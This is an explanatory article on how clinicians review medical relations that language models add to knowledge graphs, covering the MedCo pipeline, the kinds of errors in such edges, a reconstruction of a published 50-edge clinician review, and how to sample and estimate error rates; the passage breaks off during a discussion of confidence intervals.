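# Clinician review of medical relations inferred by language models

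## How language models link medical codes, and how a link can be wrong

Clinician review of inferred medical relations is a method for checking medical claims that a language model has added to a database. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire a good deal of medical knowledge from training on very large amounts of text. Researchers use that knowledge to fill in knowledge graphs, networks in which each point represents a medical concept and each line represents a claim about two of them, such as that a drug treats a disease. Because the models also hallucinate, producing fluent claims that have no adequate basis, some builders ask clinicians to rate a sample of the lines. How much the ratings can establish depends on how the lines were added and how a line can be wrong.

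### Codes, edges and the gaps between code systems

Hospitals record much of what happens to a patient as codes. US hospitals use ICD-10-CM, the national version of the International Classification of Diseases, for diagnoses and ICD-10-PCS for inpatient procedures. In ICD-10-CM, for example, E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. Both lists are too detailed for most statistics, so the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) provides tools that group the codes. AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses* groups more than 70,000 diagnosis codes into over 530 categories, and its *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-PCS Procedures* groups more than 80,000 procedure codes into over 320. Researchers often call these categories CCS groups, after the older version of the tool.

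Researchers usually code medications with the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which has five levels. The WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology's *Structure and principles* uses metformin as its example: A (alimentary tract and metabolism), A10 (drugs used in diabetes), A10B (blood glucose lowering drugs other than insulins), A10BA (biguanides), and A10BA02 (metformin).

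An edge joins two such codes with a named relation, usually one that runs in a particular direction:

metformin (A10BA02) → `treats` → type 2 diabetes (E11.9)

The name in the middle is the relation type. Changing it to `causes_adverse_event`, or swapping the two codes, produces a different claim about the same pair.

The official vocabularies don't contain all the edges people need, because they were built for other purposes. ICD and the CCS groups classify diagnoses and procedures separately, with no edges between the two. ATC normally gives a drug a single code even if doctors use it for several conditions, and some of its groups deliberately don't specify a main use. For example, calcium channel blockers have their own group, which avoids stating whether they are mainly used for coronary heart disease or hypertension. SNOMED CT, a much richer clinical vocabulary, defines a disease by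 attributes such as its site in the body and its causative agent, but *Semantic Deep Learning* points out that it lacks statements as basic as "inhaled corticosteroid treats asthma".

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges many vocabularies under shared identifiers, contains some relations between drugs and diseases, but many of them exist only at the level of a drug class. *MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) gives the example of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. UMLS may not link lisinopril itself to hypertension, so software has to find the link through the drug's class, the ACE inhibitors. Relations that involve procedures are even less complete.

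The missing links can be collected from existing drug references, but this brings its own errors. Sharp (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive drug ontology*, combined twelve sources of drug uses and found strikingly little overlap between them. Zheng, Kerchberger and colleagues (2021), in *An updated, computable MEDication-Indication resource for biomedical research*, drew 186,064 drug–indication pairs from six public resources. Of these pairs, 77.8% appeared in only one resource, and a manual review estimated that about 60% of the pairs were valid. Existing tables are therefore incomplete and often wrong, which helps to explain the appeal of simply asking a language model to build the graph.

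### The MedCo pipeline

*Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes MedCo, a system that uses a language model to link medical codes. The researchers built it at the University of Kansas to help predict a patient's diagnoses at the next hospital visit, using two public collections of de-identified records, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. MedCo first converts diagnosis and procedure codes into CCS categories and drug codes into ATC classes. In MIMIC-IV, this leaves 562 conditions, 510 drugs and 322 procedures, or about 971,000 possible pairs.

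Counting comes first. The software treats each visit as a set of codes, without duplicates, and counts the visits in which codes A and B appear together. It also counts how often A appears in one visit and B in the patient's next. From each set of counts it calculates three quantities. Writing x for a count, |C| for the number of distinct codes and α for a small constant, the first is a smoothed conditional probability:

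P(B given A) = (x(A,B) + α) / (x(A) + α|C|)

This is roughly the share of visits with A that also have B; the constant keeps a pair that never occurred from getting a probability of exactly zero. The second, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares the observed frequency of the pair with the frequency that two unrelated codes would show:

PMI(A,B) = log₂ [ p(A,B) / (p(A) × p(B)) ]

A PMI of 0 means that the codes meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and a PMI of 1 means twice as often. For consecutive visits, p(A) refers to the earlier visit and p(B) to the later one. The third quantity is the p-value of a chi-square test on a table with four cells (both codes, A alone, B alone, neither):

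χ² = sum over the four cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

MedCo then discards pairs with few joint occurrences, weak association or no statistically significant dependence. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues give p > 0.05 as an example of a failing value but give no numbers for the other cut-offs. Those cut-offs matter because a 5% significance threshold alone would keep about 48,500 of the 971,000 pairs even if all the codes were unrelated.

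The prompt for each surviving pair contains both codes with their names, parent categories and frequencies, eight statistics with a short glossary, instructions for deciding, and a list of the relation types allowed for that combination of code types. The full inventory has 28 labels.

| Code pair | Relation types particular to the pair |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis–diagnosis | `causes`, `risk_factor_for`, `leads_to`, `complicates` |
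| Medication–diagnosis | `treats`, `prevents`, `causes_adverse_event`, `contraindicated_for` |
| Procedure–diagnosis | `diagnostic_of`, `treats`, `monitors`, `contraindicated_for` |
| Medication–medication | `co_prescribed_with`, `contraindicated_with`, `interacts_with`, `substitute_for`, `combination_therapy_with` |
| Procedure–procedure | `sequential_care`, `prerequisite_for`, `alternative_to`, `performed_same_session` |
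| Procedure–medication | `requires_medication`, `premedication_for`, `post_procedure_medication_for`, `prophylaxis_with`, `adjunct_medication_for`, `contraindicates_medication` |

Every combination also allows `co_occurs_with`, for codes that often appear together without a clear causal or therapeutic link. There are also two abstention labels, `no_significant_relation` and `cannot_decide`, for every combination. The model has to return one label, the two codes in order, a confidence score and a rationale of 50 to 60 words that covers the clinical reasoning and how the statistics bear on it. The confidence score is "calibrated" in the sense that the prompt contains guidelines for choosing it.

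The model can use the abstention label `cannot_decide` to withhold judgement. The inventory defines the other abstention label, `no_significant_relation`, to mean that clinical knowledge and the data indicate no meaningful association, so this label can be false. It is also an odd label to give, since every pair that reaches the model has already passed a filter for association.

A final step removes answers with invalid labels, inconsistent directions or low confidence. It keeps false edges that have a permitted label, a consistent direction and a high confidence score. A few generic relation types account for most edges in the finished graph, while specific ones such as contraindications are much rarer.

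### One pair, with invented numbers

In an invented set of 20,000 visits, 4,000 include the diuretic furosemide, 5,000 include the CCS group "fluid and electrolyte disorders", and 1,500 include both. If the two codes were unrelated, they would be expected to appear together in 4,000 × 5,000 / 20,000 = 1,000 visits, so the PMI is log₂(1,500 / 1,000), or about 0.58. With 1,400 distinct codes and α = 0.1, the probability of the disorder given the drug is 1,500.1 / 4,140, or about 0.36, and the probability of the drug given the disorder is 1,500.1 / 5,140, or about 0.29. The chi-square statistic is about 417, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

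Now suppose the records contain 8,000 pairs of consecutive visits. Furosemide appears in 1,600 of the first visits and 1,600 of the second, and the disorder appears in 2,000 of each. If the two codes were unrelated, we would expect the drug to be followed by the disorder in about 400 pairs. This happens in 520 pairs, which gives a chi-square of 60. The disorder is followed by the drug in 416 pairs, which gives a chi-square of about 1.1 and is not significant. So the drug tends to come before the disorder.

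The pair passes, and the model might give the medically sound answer furosemide → `causes_adverse_event` → fluid and electrolyte disorders, with a confidence of 0.9 and the rationale that the drug makes the kidneys excrete salt, water and potassium.

If potassium chloride replaced furosemide and every count stayed the same, the statistics would not change, but the sensible label would be `treats`, because doctors give potassium chloride to patients who are short of potassium. The order of events would not distinguish the two cases either, because a patient prone to low potassium may take potassium chloride at one visit and have low potassium again at the next.

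Zheng and colleagues name indication and adverse effect as the two major relations between drugs and diagnoses. Either one will put both codes in a patient's record, and so will a third condition that leads to both. Heart failure, for example, leads doctors to prescribe furosemide and can disturb a patient's electrolytes by itself, so codes for furosemide and an electrolyte disorder can appear together even if the drug didn't cause the disorder. Hospital records give many chances for such overlap, since the average sample in MedCo's MIMIC-IV data has about 118 drug codes and 60 condition codes. An association also doesn't show how two concepts are related. Sharp notes that "antineoplastics" and "carcinogens" both map to cancer, although antineoplastics treat it and carcinogens cause it.

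Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues call their graph evidence-grounded, which is accurate for the choice of which codes to link. The relation named on each link, however, comes mostly from what the model learned in training, because the prompt instructs the model to put clinical plausibility first and use the statistics as support. That instruction is probably right, since the counts are little help in determining how two codes are related, but it means a low p-value is no reason to believe that a label such as `treats` is correct.

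### What can be wrong with an edge

*Darth Vecdor* (Handler, 2025) presents a second system, open-source software that goes through a list of medical terms, asks a language model a question about each one, such as which medications treat it, and stores the answers as edges. It doesn't use patient statistics. Handler, a physician, worked mainly with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model. In his informal review, the relationships seemed valid far more often than not. He describes the kinds of failure he saw but doesn't report their rates.

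One of his examples of an erroneous answer is anticoagulation as a common treatment for haemorrhage. Anticoagulants prevent clotting, so they generally cause bleeding. The edge is dangerously false, but only its relation type is wrong. The two codes are related, and the edge would be correct with `causes_adverse_event` in place of `treats`. A filter like MedCo's would accept such an edge, because patients who bleed on anticoagulants have both codes in their records.

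Other false edges can be corrected only by relabeling them `co_occurs_with` or by abstaining. Qu and Färber deliberately create such edges for their benchmark by taking two true facts about one patient and swapping the drugs. If a patient takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and omeprazole for acid reflux, the swap would produce the claim that lisinopril treats reflux. The patient's record contains both the drug and the condition, but not that relation between them.

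Errors in direction are easier to miss. In MedCo's inventory, A `complicates` B means that A arises as a complication in the course of B, so kidney disease `complicates` diabetes. If the link is reversed, it reads "diabetes complicates kidney disease". This sounds natural to a doctor, who may well take it to mean that diabetes makes kidney disease harder to manage, but under the inventory's definition it means that the diabetes arose from the kidney disease. Some procedure–medication labels can cause similar confusion, because the inventory lists the procedure first, while a label such as `post_procedure_medication_for` only makes sense with the medication first. The order makes no difference for `co_occurs_with` or `interacts_with`.

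An edge is unsupported if nobody has found adequate evidence for it, though it may still be true. Zheng and colleagues found one in a reputable source, which linked the drug amiloride to pancreatic disease although the drug had been tested only on pancreatic cancer cell lines. Those tests don't show that amiloride fails in patients, but they aren't adequate grounds for writing `treats`. Qu and Färber base their benchmark on this distinction between truth and support, but they call a statement supported when the individual patient's record bears it out. In a general graph, the support has to come from medical evidence at large. A hallucinated edge, one that a model asserts without adequate basis, can be false or merely unsupported, so a reviewer who looks only for falsehoods will approve many unsupported edges.

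The codes themselves can also be wrong. Handler found that the model seemed far more likely to hallucinate when he asked for structured codes than when he asked for free text, though he gives no figures. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* told GPT-4o to name diseases in words because identifiers may be prone to hallucination.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. When the models assigned SNOMED CT codes to hospital discharge summaries from memory, 19% to 55% of the distinct codes they produced did not exist. When they chose from retrieved candidates instead, the share fell to almost zero.

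A code that exists but means something else is harder to spot than one that doesn't exist. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, call the first a "misuse" hallucination and the second a "nonsense" one. Looking codes up in the catalogue exposes only the nonsense. Misuse is also common. When Born and colleagues marked the exact phrases for the models to code and set the nonexistent codes aside, only 35% to 52% of the remaining codes matched the reference. That reference favours the commercial product of the researchers' own company, so the true match rates may be somewhat higher.

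MedCo avoids most of this by putting the codes and their names into the prompt, but mismatches can still enter earlier, when software translates the original hospital codes into broader groups. With Handler's method, they can enter later, because he collects answers as free text and then has to match them to codes. He found this matching was not accurate enough when it relied on comparing numerical representations of the wording.

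A link can also be faulty because its terms are too broad. Handler's model would answer "antibiotics" even when he asked for something specific. In MedCo, the broad terms come from the code groups. "Potassium chloride treats fluid and electrolyte disorders" is true of low potassium, but the same group includes high potassium, for which the drug is harmful. Whether the link is correct depends on how the reader interprets the group name.

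### Inferred and extracted edges

A model proposed MedCo's and Handler's edges from its general knowledge, and no source text states them. These edges are inferred, whereas an extracted edge comes from a particular text. A single graph can contain both kinds. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, took its edges between medical questions and diagnoses directly from a model's extraction. For the edges between diagnoses and findings, it gave a model the findings that occurred alongside each diagnosis, with counts, and had the model choose among six relation types. This produced 52,082 inferred edges by much the same method as MedCo's.

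To check an extracted edge, a reviewer reads the source passage and decides whether it supports the claim, which a careful reader can often do in a minute. Software can do part of this check. *Clinical Graph-JEPA* (2026) stores the words cited as evidence for each medication–diagnosis link and checks whether they appear in the patient narrative. The paper calls these links "inferred", but they are closer to extracted edges in the sense used here. A quotation can appear in the narrative without supporting the claim. The narrative is also machine-generated, and an edge extracted faithfully from a mistaken text will still be mistaken.

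An inferred edge has no such passage. The reviewer has to rely on memory or search the medical literature, and a search that finds nothing leaves the question open, since the evidence may be somewhere nobody looked. MedCo supplies a rationale that reads like evidence, but the same model wrote it in the same answer as the label. If the model has misjudged the relation, the rationale will usually be a fluent argument for the wrong label. The statistics it quotes are real, but they describe the association between the codes, not the relation the model inferred. To assess hallucination in the relations, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues had two clinicians review a sample of 50 edges.

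## A published review of 50 links

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues published MedCo in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing. Most of the paper is about predicting diagnoses. The clinician review takes up one paragraph of the main text and a short appendix, but the appendix has enough figures to work out most of the two clinicians' ratings.

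### The procedure and the published result

The researchers sampled from the finished graph, so the review covers only edges that had survived MedCo's final clean-up. They took the 10 relation types that the model had assigned most often and selected five edges of each. Two clinicians from the University of Kansas Health System then rated all 50 edges independently on this scale:

- 1: wrong
- 2: somewhat wrong
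- 3: not sure, or depends on context
- 4: somewhat correct
- 5: correct

The clinicians relied on general clinical knowledge and didn't consider any particular patient. For an edge such as furosemide → `causes_adverse_event` → fluid and electrolyte disorders, a reviewer would decide whether the drug can cause those disorders. This approach suits the graph because MedCo applies the same edges to every patient.

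The researchers averaged the two ratings for each edge, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of these averages for each relation type and for all 50 edges. The overall mean was 4.84, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

The 0.29 describes how far the scores of individual edges spread around the mean of 4.84, not a margin of error for the graph. It also doesn't show how far the two clinicians differed, because each score is the average of their ratings. An edge rated 5 and 3 gets the same score as an edge rated 4 twice. The main text says that the mean indicates "high agreement with the clinical validity of the sampled relations". Here, "agreement" means that the clinicians agreed with the edges, though a hurried reader could think they agreed with each other.

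| Relation type | What an edge from A to B claims | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `treats` | A treats or manages B | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| `risk_factor_for` | A makes B more likely | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| `post_procedure_medication_for` | Patients commonly receive drug B after procedure A | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| `complicates` | A arises as a complication in the course of B | 4.90 | 0.22 |
| `interacts_with` | Drugs A and B have a clinically meaningful interaction | 4.90 | 0.22 |
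| `leads_to` | A typically comes before B, as an earlier condition or stage | 4.90 | 0.22 |
| `co_prescribed_with` | Doctors intentionally prescribe A and B together | 4.80 | 0.27 |
| `co_occurs_with` | A and B often appear together without a clear causal link | 4.80 | 0.45 |
| `causes_adverse_event` | Drug A may cause B as an adverse reaction | 4.70 | 0.27 |
| `no_significant_relation` | A and B have no clinically meaningful association | 4.40 | 0.42 |
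| All 50 edges | | 4.84 | 0.29 |

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues conclude that the relations are largely clinically valid, noting that every type averaged at least 4.40. They say the result fits the safeguards in their method: the statistical filter, the fixed list of labels with its option to abstain, and the final clean-up. They call the review "limited in scale" and an initial validation, but only in the appendix. In the paper's conclusion they claim "strong clinical validity", and in the limitations section they discuss only the computing resources required.

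The appendix also says that the prompting strategy "substantially mitigates unsupported edge generation", but the review can't establish this. To find out whether the strategy reduces bad edges, the researchers would have needed clinicians to rate edges from a simpler strategy too, such as a prompt without the statistics, and they made no such comparison. The scale also measures only whether an edge is correct, so an unsupported edge that sounds plausible can still get a 5.

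### Recovering the edge scores

The researchers didn't publish the 50 scores, but they can be calculated from their table. Each clinician gave a whole number from 1 to 5, so the average for an edge is a multiple of 0.5. Only a few sets of five such averages have any given mean, and only one of those sets has the reported standard deviation.

For example, `causes_adverse_event` has a mean of 4.70. Its five scores must therefore add up to 23.5, which is 1.5 points below the maximum of 25. Five edges can lose 1.5 points in steps of 0.5 in only three ways:

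| Five scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4.5, 4 | 0.45 |
| 5, 5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 0.27 |

These values come from the usual formula for a sample, with n = 5 edges:

s = √[ sum of (score − mean)² / (n − 1) ]

In the last row, two scores lie 0.3 above the mean and three lie 0.2 below it. The squares add up to 0.30. Dividing by 4 gives 0.075, and the square root of that is 0.27, the published value. So three of the five edges scored 4.5 and the other two scored 5. (Some software divides by n instead of n − 1. That version would give 0.60, 0.40 and 0.24 for the three rows, so the researchers can't have used it.)

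The standard deviation matters most where two types have the same mean. Both `co_occurs_with` and `co_prescribed_with` average 4.80, so each lost one point in total. In `co_occurs_with`, the deviation is 0.45, which means a single edge lost the whole point. In `co_prescribed_with`, it is 0.27, which means two edges lost half a point each. `no_significant_relation` has the most combinations to check. It lost three points, which can be spread over five edges in ten ways, and only one of these gives a deviation of 0.42.

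| Relation types | Recovered scores in each type |
|---|---|
| `treats`, `risk_factor_for`, `post_procedure_medication_for` | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| `complicates`, `interacts_with`, `leads_to` | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4.5 |
| `co_prescribed_with` | 5, 5, 5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| `co_occurs_with` | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |
| `causes_adverse_event` | 5, 5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| `no_significant_relation` | 5, 4.5, 4.5, 4, 4 |

Across all ten types, 37 edges scored 5, ten scored 4.5 and three scored 4. The mean of these scores is (37 × 5 + 10 × 4.5 + 3 × 4) / 50 = 242 / 50 = 4.84, and their standard deviation is 0.29. Both match the published overall figures, which provide a check because the reconstruction didn't use them.

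### What the individual ratings must have been

A score of 5 means both clinicians gave a 5, and a score of 4.5 means one gave a 5 and the other a 4. A score of 4 can come from either two 4s or a 5 and a 3.

No edge scored below 4, so neither clinician gave any edge a 1 or a 2. A 2 from one and a 5 from the other would have given a score of only 3.5. Of the 100 ratings, at most three were 3s and between 84 and 87 were 5s.

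The clinicians gave identical ratings to the 37 edges that scored 5, and possibly to some or all of the three that scored 4. Their raw agreement was therefore 74% to 80% (37 to 40 of the 50 edges).

The number of edges the clinicians accepted depends on the rating required. If an edge counts as correct only when both clinicians gave it a 5, they accepted 37 of the 50, or 74%. If a 4 is enough, they accepted between 47 and 50, or 94% to 100%. The mean of 4.84 doesn't show this difference, and the paper doesn't define "somewhat correct", the rating one clinician chose for three of the five `causes_adverse_event` edges. The clinician may have thought that the reaction was rare, that it occurred with only some drugs in the class, or that the whole claim was slightly doubtful, and each of these would call for a different correction to the graph.

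Even so, the result is favourable. The researchers were looking for hallucinated relations, and neither clinician called any of the 50 links wrong or even somewhat wrong.

### Edges that claim very little

Some of the 50 edges were much easier to get right than others. MedCo's filter had already selected pairs of codes that were associated in hospital records, so `co_occurs_with`, which means that two codes often appear together, was almost certain to be true of any pair the model received.

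The model can still wrongly use `co_occurs_with` where a more specific label belongs. If it had given this label to furosemide and electrolyte disorders, the edge would leave out that the drug can cause the disorders. The label would be wrong by the inventory's definition, but a clinician who read it literally might still give it a 5 because the two codes do occur together.

`co_prescribed_with` implies slightly more, because it means that doctors combine the two drugs intentionally. But hospital patients often receive dozens of drugs, so two common ones will share many records even if nobody chose them as a pair. The filter had again already selected pairs that appear together in records, and a clinician who regularly sees both drugs on the same chart has little reason to object to the link.

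The lowest-scoring type, `no_significant_relation`, has two meanings. The paper's main text treats it as an abstention label for cases where neither clinical knowledge nor the statistics support a confident choice, but the inventory defines it as a positive finding of no association. A clinician could therefore be rating whether it was reasonable for the model to abstain or whether the two codes are unrelated, and the answers can differ for the same edge.

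Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues find the low score of 4.40 unsurprising, because such labels can depend more on context than a firm clinical claim does. That is plausible, and it is also hard to confirm that two conditions or drugs are unrelated. A clinician has to think of every way in which they might be connected, and these particular pairs had passed a test for association. A wrong `no_significant_relation` also has little to do with the hallucination that the review was meant to assess, because it means the model missed a relation rather than invented one.

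These three types make up 15 of the 50 edges. The other 35 make more specific medical claims, and their scores add up to 172, a mean of 4.91. Of those 35, 29 got a 5 from both clinicians and six got a 5 and a 4. So the undemanding labels didn't inflate the published average. However, 35 edges are too few to rule out a modest error rate, and the review included none of the contraindication labels.

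Neither clinician chose "not sure, or depends on context" for any of these 35, which is odd because many claims about MedCo's broad code groups depend on context, as with potassium chloride and electrolyte disorders. The sampled edges may all have been clear-cut, or the clinicians may have read each group name in whatever way made the edge true. The paper doesn't list the edges, so readers can't tell which.

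### What the paper does not report

Without the list, other clinicians also can't rate the same edges, and readers can't judge how difficult they were. An edge as well known as metformin treating type 2 diabetes would count the same as an obscure interaction between two rarely used drugs. The paper says that the researchers selected five edges of each type, but not whether they did so at random or whether the edges came from the MIMIC-III graph, the MIMIC-IV graph or both.

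The individual ratings and any coefficient of agreement between the clinicians are also missing. The reconstruction recovers the pair of ratings for 47 edges, but not which clinician gave which rating. One clinician may have given all ten 4s in the edges that scored 4.5, or each may have given five. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of chance-corrected agreement, depends on how the ratings were divided between the clinicians.

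The paper doesn't describe what the clinicians saw when they rated an edge. They may have seen the model's rationale, the statistics and the confidence score. A clinician who reads a fluent argument for a label before judging it may be more likely to accept the label, particularly in an unfamiliar specialty. If the clinicians saw only the two codes and the relation, their ratings are better evidence, because they had to do the medical reasoning themselves.

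It would also help to know whether the clinicians had the definitions of the labels. The `complicates` label is easy to read backwards, and its edges scored 4.90. The `post_procedure_medication_for` edges scored a perfect 5.00, although the label makes no literal sense in the inventory's order. The model may have put the drug first in the edges it returned. If it didn't, the clinicians either knew the definition or inferred the intended meaning and rated that. If they rated the inferred meaning throughout, they may have approved some reversed edges of other types, where direction changes the medical claim.

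The paper doesn't mention including any edges known to be false as a check on the reviewers. This may be the most serious omission, because the clinicians gave no low ratings. If the researchers had mixed in ten such edges and the clinicians had rated them 1 or 2, the high ratings for the rest would be much more convincing. The reported ratings could have come from two careful reviewers judging 50 correct edges, or from two hurried reviewers approving anything that sounded medical.

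MedCo's success at prediction doesn't fill this gap. On MIMIC-IV, adding the graph to a basic prediction model raised its AUPRC, a measure of how well it picks out the diagnoses that later occur, from 45.10 to 48.55. Adding the details of each edge, including the confidence scores and statistics, raised it only to 48.72. A mislabeled edge still joins two codes that tend to appear in the same patients, and that alone could help a model predict diagnoses. The researchers could have tested the labels by shuffling them among the edges and measuring how much the predictions worsened. Instead, they removed whole categories of edges, such as all those between procedures and medications. That test shows that the links are useful, but not that the relation types are right.

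The paper doesn't name the language model that inferred the relations. It names Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, but MedCo uses that model to turn descriptions of the codes into numbers for the prediction system. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *REFINE*, reuse the method and call its relation types and representative edges "clinically validated", but they don't name the model either. Anyone who builds a similar graph therefore can't tell whether the model behind the 4.84 was stronger or weaker than theirs.

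## Choosing which links to review, and how many

MedCo's reviewers rated five edges from each of ten relation types, regardless of how common each type was. Whether that is sensible depends on what the graph's builder wants to know, because a sample that answers one question well can be almost useless for another. A builder who feeds the whole graph into a prediction model mostly needs the overall share of false edges. One who is deciding which relation types to keep needs an error rate for each type. If doctors will see individual edges, the builder needs to know whether the graph contains even a few dangerous errors.

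Ojha and Talukdar (2016) complained in *KGEval* that researchers had worked hard on building graphs automatically but had largely ignored how to estimate their accuracy. They wanted an overall figure to show how well the building process worked, and a figure for each relation type to show where it needs fixing. The usual formulas for both assume that each edge is either correct or false, and that reviewers recognize every false edge they see.

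### Checking every edge

Experts can check the whole graph instead of a sample. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge graph construction for heart failure using large language models*, did this for a graph of 10,734 edges. GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, extracted relations from guidelines, expert consensus statements and papers, and proposed more edges to fill gaps. Three senior heart specialists then corrected the errors and added what was missing. When they disagreed about an edge, the majority decided.

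Checking each passage of 500 to 700 words took an average of 32.1 minutes. All 287 passages took about 154 hours, or about 460 if each of the three experts spent an average of 32.1 minutes per passage. If the total was 154 hours, each edge took less than a minute on average. Inferred edges would often take longer because they have no source passage to check against.

The full check was probably worth the time for this graph. Only about 81% of the relations the model extracted were correct in a test against the experts' own annotations. Reviewing a sample of a few hundred edges would have revealed the problem but left most of the false edges in place.

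Review time grows with the size of the graph. If two reviewers each spent two minutes on every one of the 52,082 inferred edges in *Synthetic Hospital*, they would need about 3,500 hours in total. Most builders of large graphs will have to review only a sample of the edges.

### Ways to draw a sample

A hypothetical graph has 10,000 edges. Of these, 8,000 link two codes that occur together, 1,900 link a disease to something that treats it, and 100 are contraindications, which link a drug to a condition whose patients should not normally be given it. The reviewers have time for 60 edges.

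In a simple random sample, every edge has the same chance of selection. About 48 of the 60 would be co-occurrence edges and 11 or 12 would be treatment edges. The sample would contain no contraindications about 55% of the time. Proportional sampling divides the graph into strata, here the three relation types, and allocates reviews to each in proportion to its size. The split then no longer depends on chance, but contraindications still get only one review.

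Neyman allocation refines proportional sampling by making the number of reviews in a stratum proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. For correct-or-false judgements with an error rate e, the standard deviation is √[e(1 − e)], so strata with very few errors need fewer reviews for their size. The builder has to guess the error rates in advance. Guesses of 1%, 5% and 30% for the three types would result in 38, 20 and 2 reviews, respectively. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for evaluating AI systems that offers both proportional and Neyman allocation.

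Even this allocation, which is designed to give the most precise overall error rate, assigns very few reviews to contraindications, because they make up only 1% of the graph. Equal sampling gives them as many reviews as any other type. Risk-weighted sampling gives them more, because the builder assigns reviews according to the harm a false edge could do. No formula supplies the right weights, so someone with clinical knowledge has to choose them.

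| Design | Co-occurrence | Treatment | Contraindication | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 48 | about 11 | usually 0 or 1 | Overall error rate |
| Proportional | 48 | 11 | 1 | Overall error rate |
| Neyman | 38 | 20 | 2 | Overall error rate, if the guesses are roughly right |
| Equal per type | 20 | 20 | 20 | Comparing relation types |
| Risk-weighted (one possible split) | 10 | 20 | 30 | Dangerous errors in the contraindications |

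Links can be stratified by the model's reported confidence instead of by relation type, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does with a model's answers. A model that reports 90% confidence when it is right 60% of the time can still supply useful strata, provided that its errors are more common at some scores than at others. MedCo already attaches a confidence score to every edge, so its builders could have tried this without generating new scores.

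Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, in *LLMs as Stratification Signal*, ask language models to predict which edges are correct. They use the combined predictions only to group edges into strata, and humans still judge the sampled edges. This reduced review effort by 11% to 54% compared with using no strata or basing them on the graph's structure. If the predictions are poor, the saving is lost, but the estimate remains valid.

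### From the sample to the whole graph

Suppose the builder chooses equal sampling, and the reviewers find no false edges among the 20 co-occurrence edges, one among the 20 treatment edges and six among the 20 contraindications. Seven of the 60 edges are false, a raw error rate of 11.7%. But contraindications make up a third of the sample and only a hundredth of the graph. To correct for this, the builder multiplies each type's error rate by its share of the graph and adds the results:

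overall error rate = W₁e₁ + W₂e₂ + W₃e₃

Here W is a type's share of all edges, and e is the error rate in the sample of that type. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula for accuracy instead of error.

| Relation type | Edges in graph | Share (W) | False in sample | Error rate (e) | W × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | 8,000 | 80% | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0.00% |
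| Treatment | 1,900 | 19% | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.95% |
| Contraindication | 100 | 1% | 6 of 20 | 30% | 0.30% |
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 7 of 60 | 11.7% (raw) | 1.25% (weighted) |

The weighted rate of 1.25% corresponds to about 125 false edges in the graph. Builders can use this rate to decide whether the graph as a whole is accurate enough, for instance to train a prediction model that uses all of it. To decide what to do with the contraindications, they should use the 30% rate. Builders should not show contraindications to doctors with that many errors, and since there are only 100, clinicians could check them all.

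The raw 11.7% is the share of the 60 reviewed edges that need correcting. It depends on how the builder happened to divide the reviews, so it doesn't help with either decision. With the same error rates and a split of 10, 20 and 30, it would have been 16.7%.

MedCo's mean rating of 4.84 is also unweighted, so each type counts equally whatever its size. Weighting by size would change little, because the means for the ten types run from 4.40 to 5.00 and any weighted mean must fall in that range.

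The weighted formula also helps when a graph grows. Gao and colleagues treat each batch of new edges as another stratum, so reviewers only have to sample the additions. If the builder adds 2,000 edges and a sample suggests that 4% of them are false, the new overall rate is (10,000 × 1.25% + 2,000 × 4%) / 12,000, or about 1.7%. This works only if the old edges don't change. If the builder reruns the whole pipeline with a newer model, reviewers need to draw a new sample from the entire graph.

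All these estimates depend on random selection within each stratum. In the invented graph, reviewers found 53 correct edges and 7 false ones, and nobody looked at the other 9,940. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also calculates that, without random selection, these judgements would be compatible with any accuracy from 0.53% to 99.93%. A builder who picks 60 edges by hand, perhaps because they look interesting or easy to judge, learns only whether those 60 are correct.

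### How far off the estimate could be

With only 20 edges from a type, the true error rate could be well above or below the rate in the sample. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval, known as the Wald interval, is

e ± 1.96 √[e(1 − e) / n]

where n is the number of edges reviewed. It works badly for accurate graphs. If reviewers find no errors, e is zero, the part after the ± is zero too, and the formula puts the error rate at exactly 0% with no uncertainty.

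In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, Marchesin and Silvello (2024) simulated reviews that stopped as soon as the margin of error fell to five percentage points. One set of facts, from the general-knowledge graph YAGO, was about 99% accurate. A review of this set could stop after 30 facts if all of them were correct, because the interval then had no width. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in only 20% of the simulations, instead of the expected 95% or so.

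They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

[e + z²/2n ± z √(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

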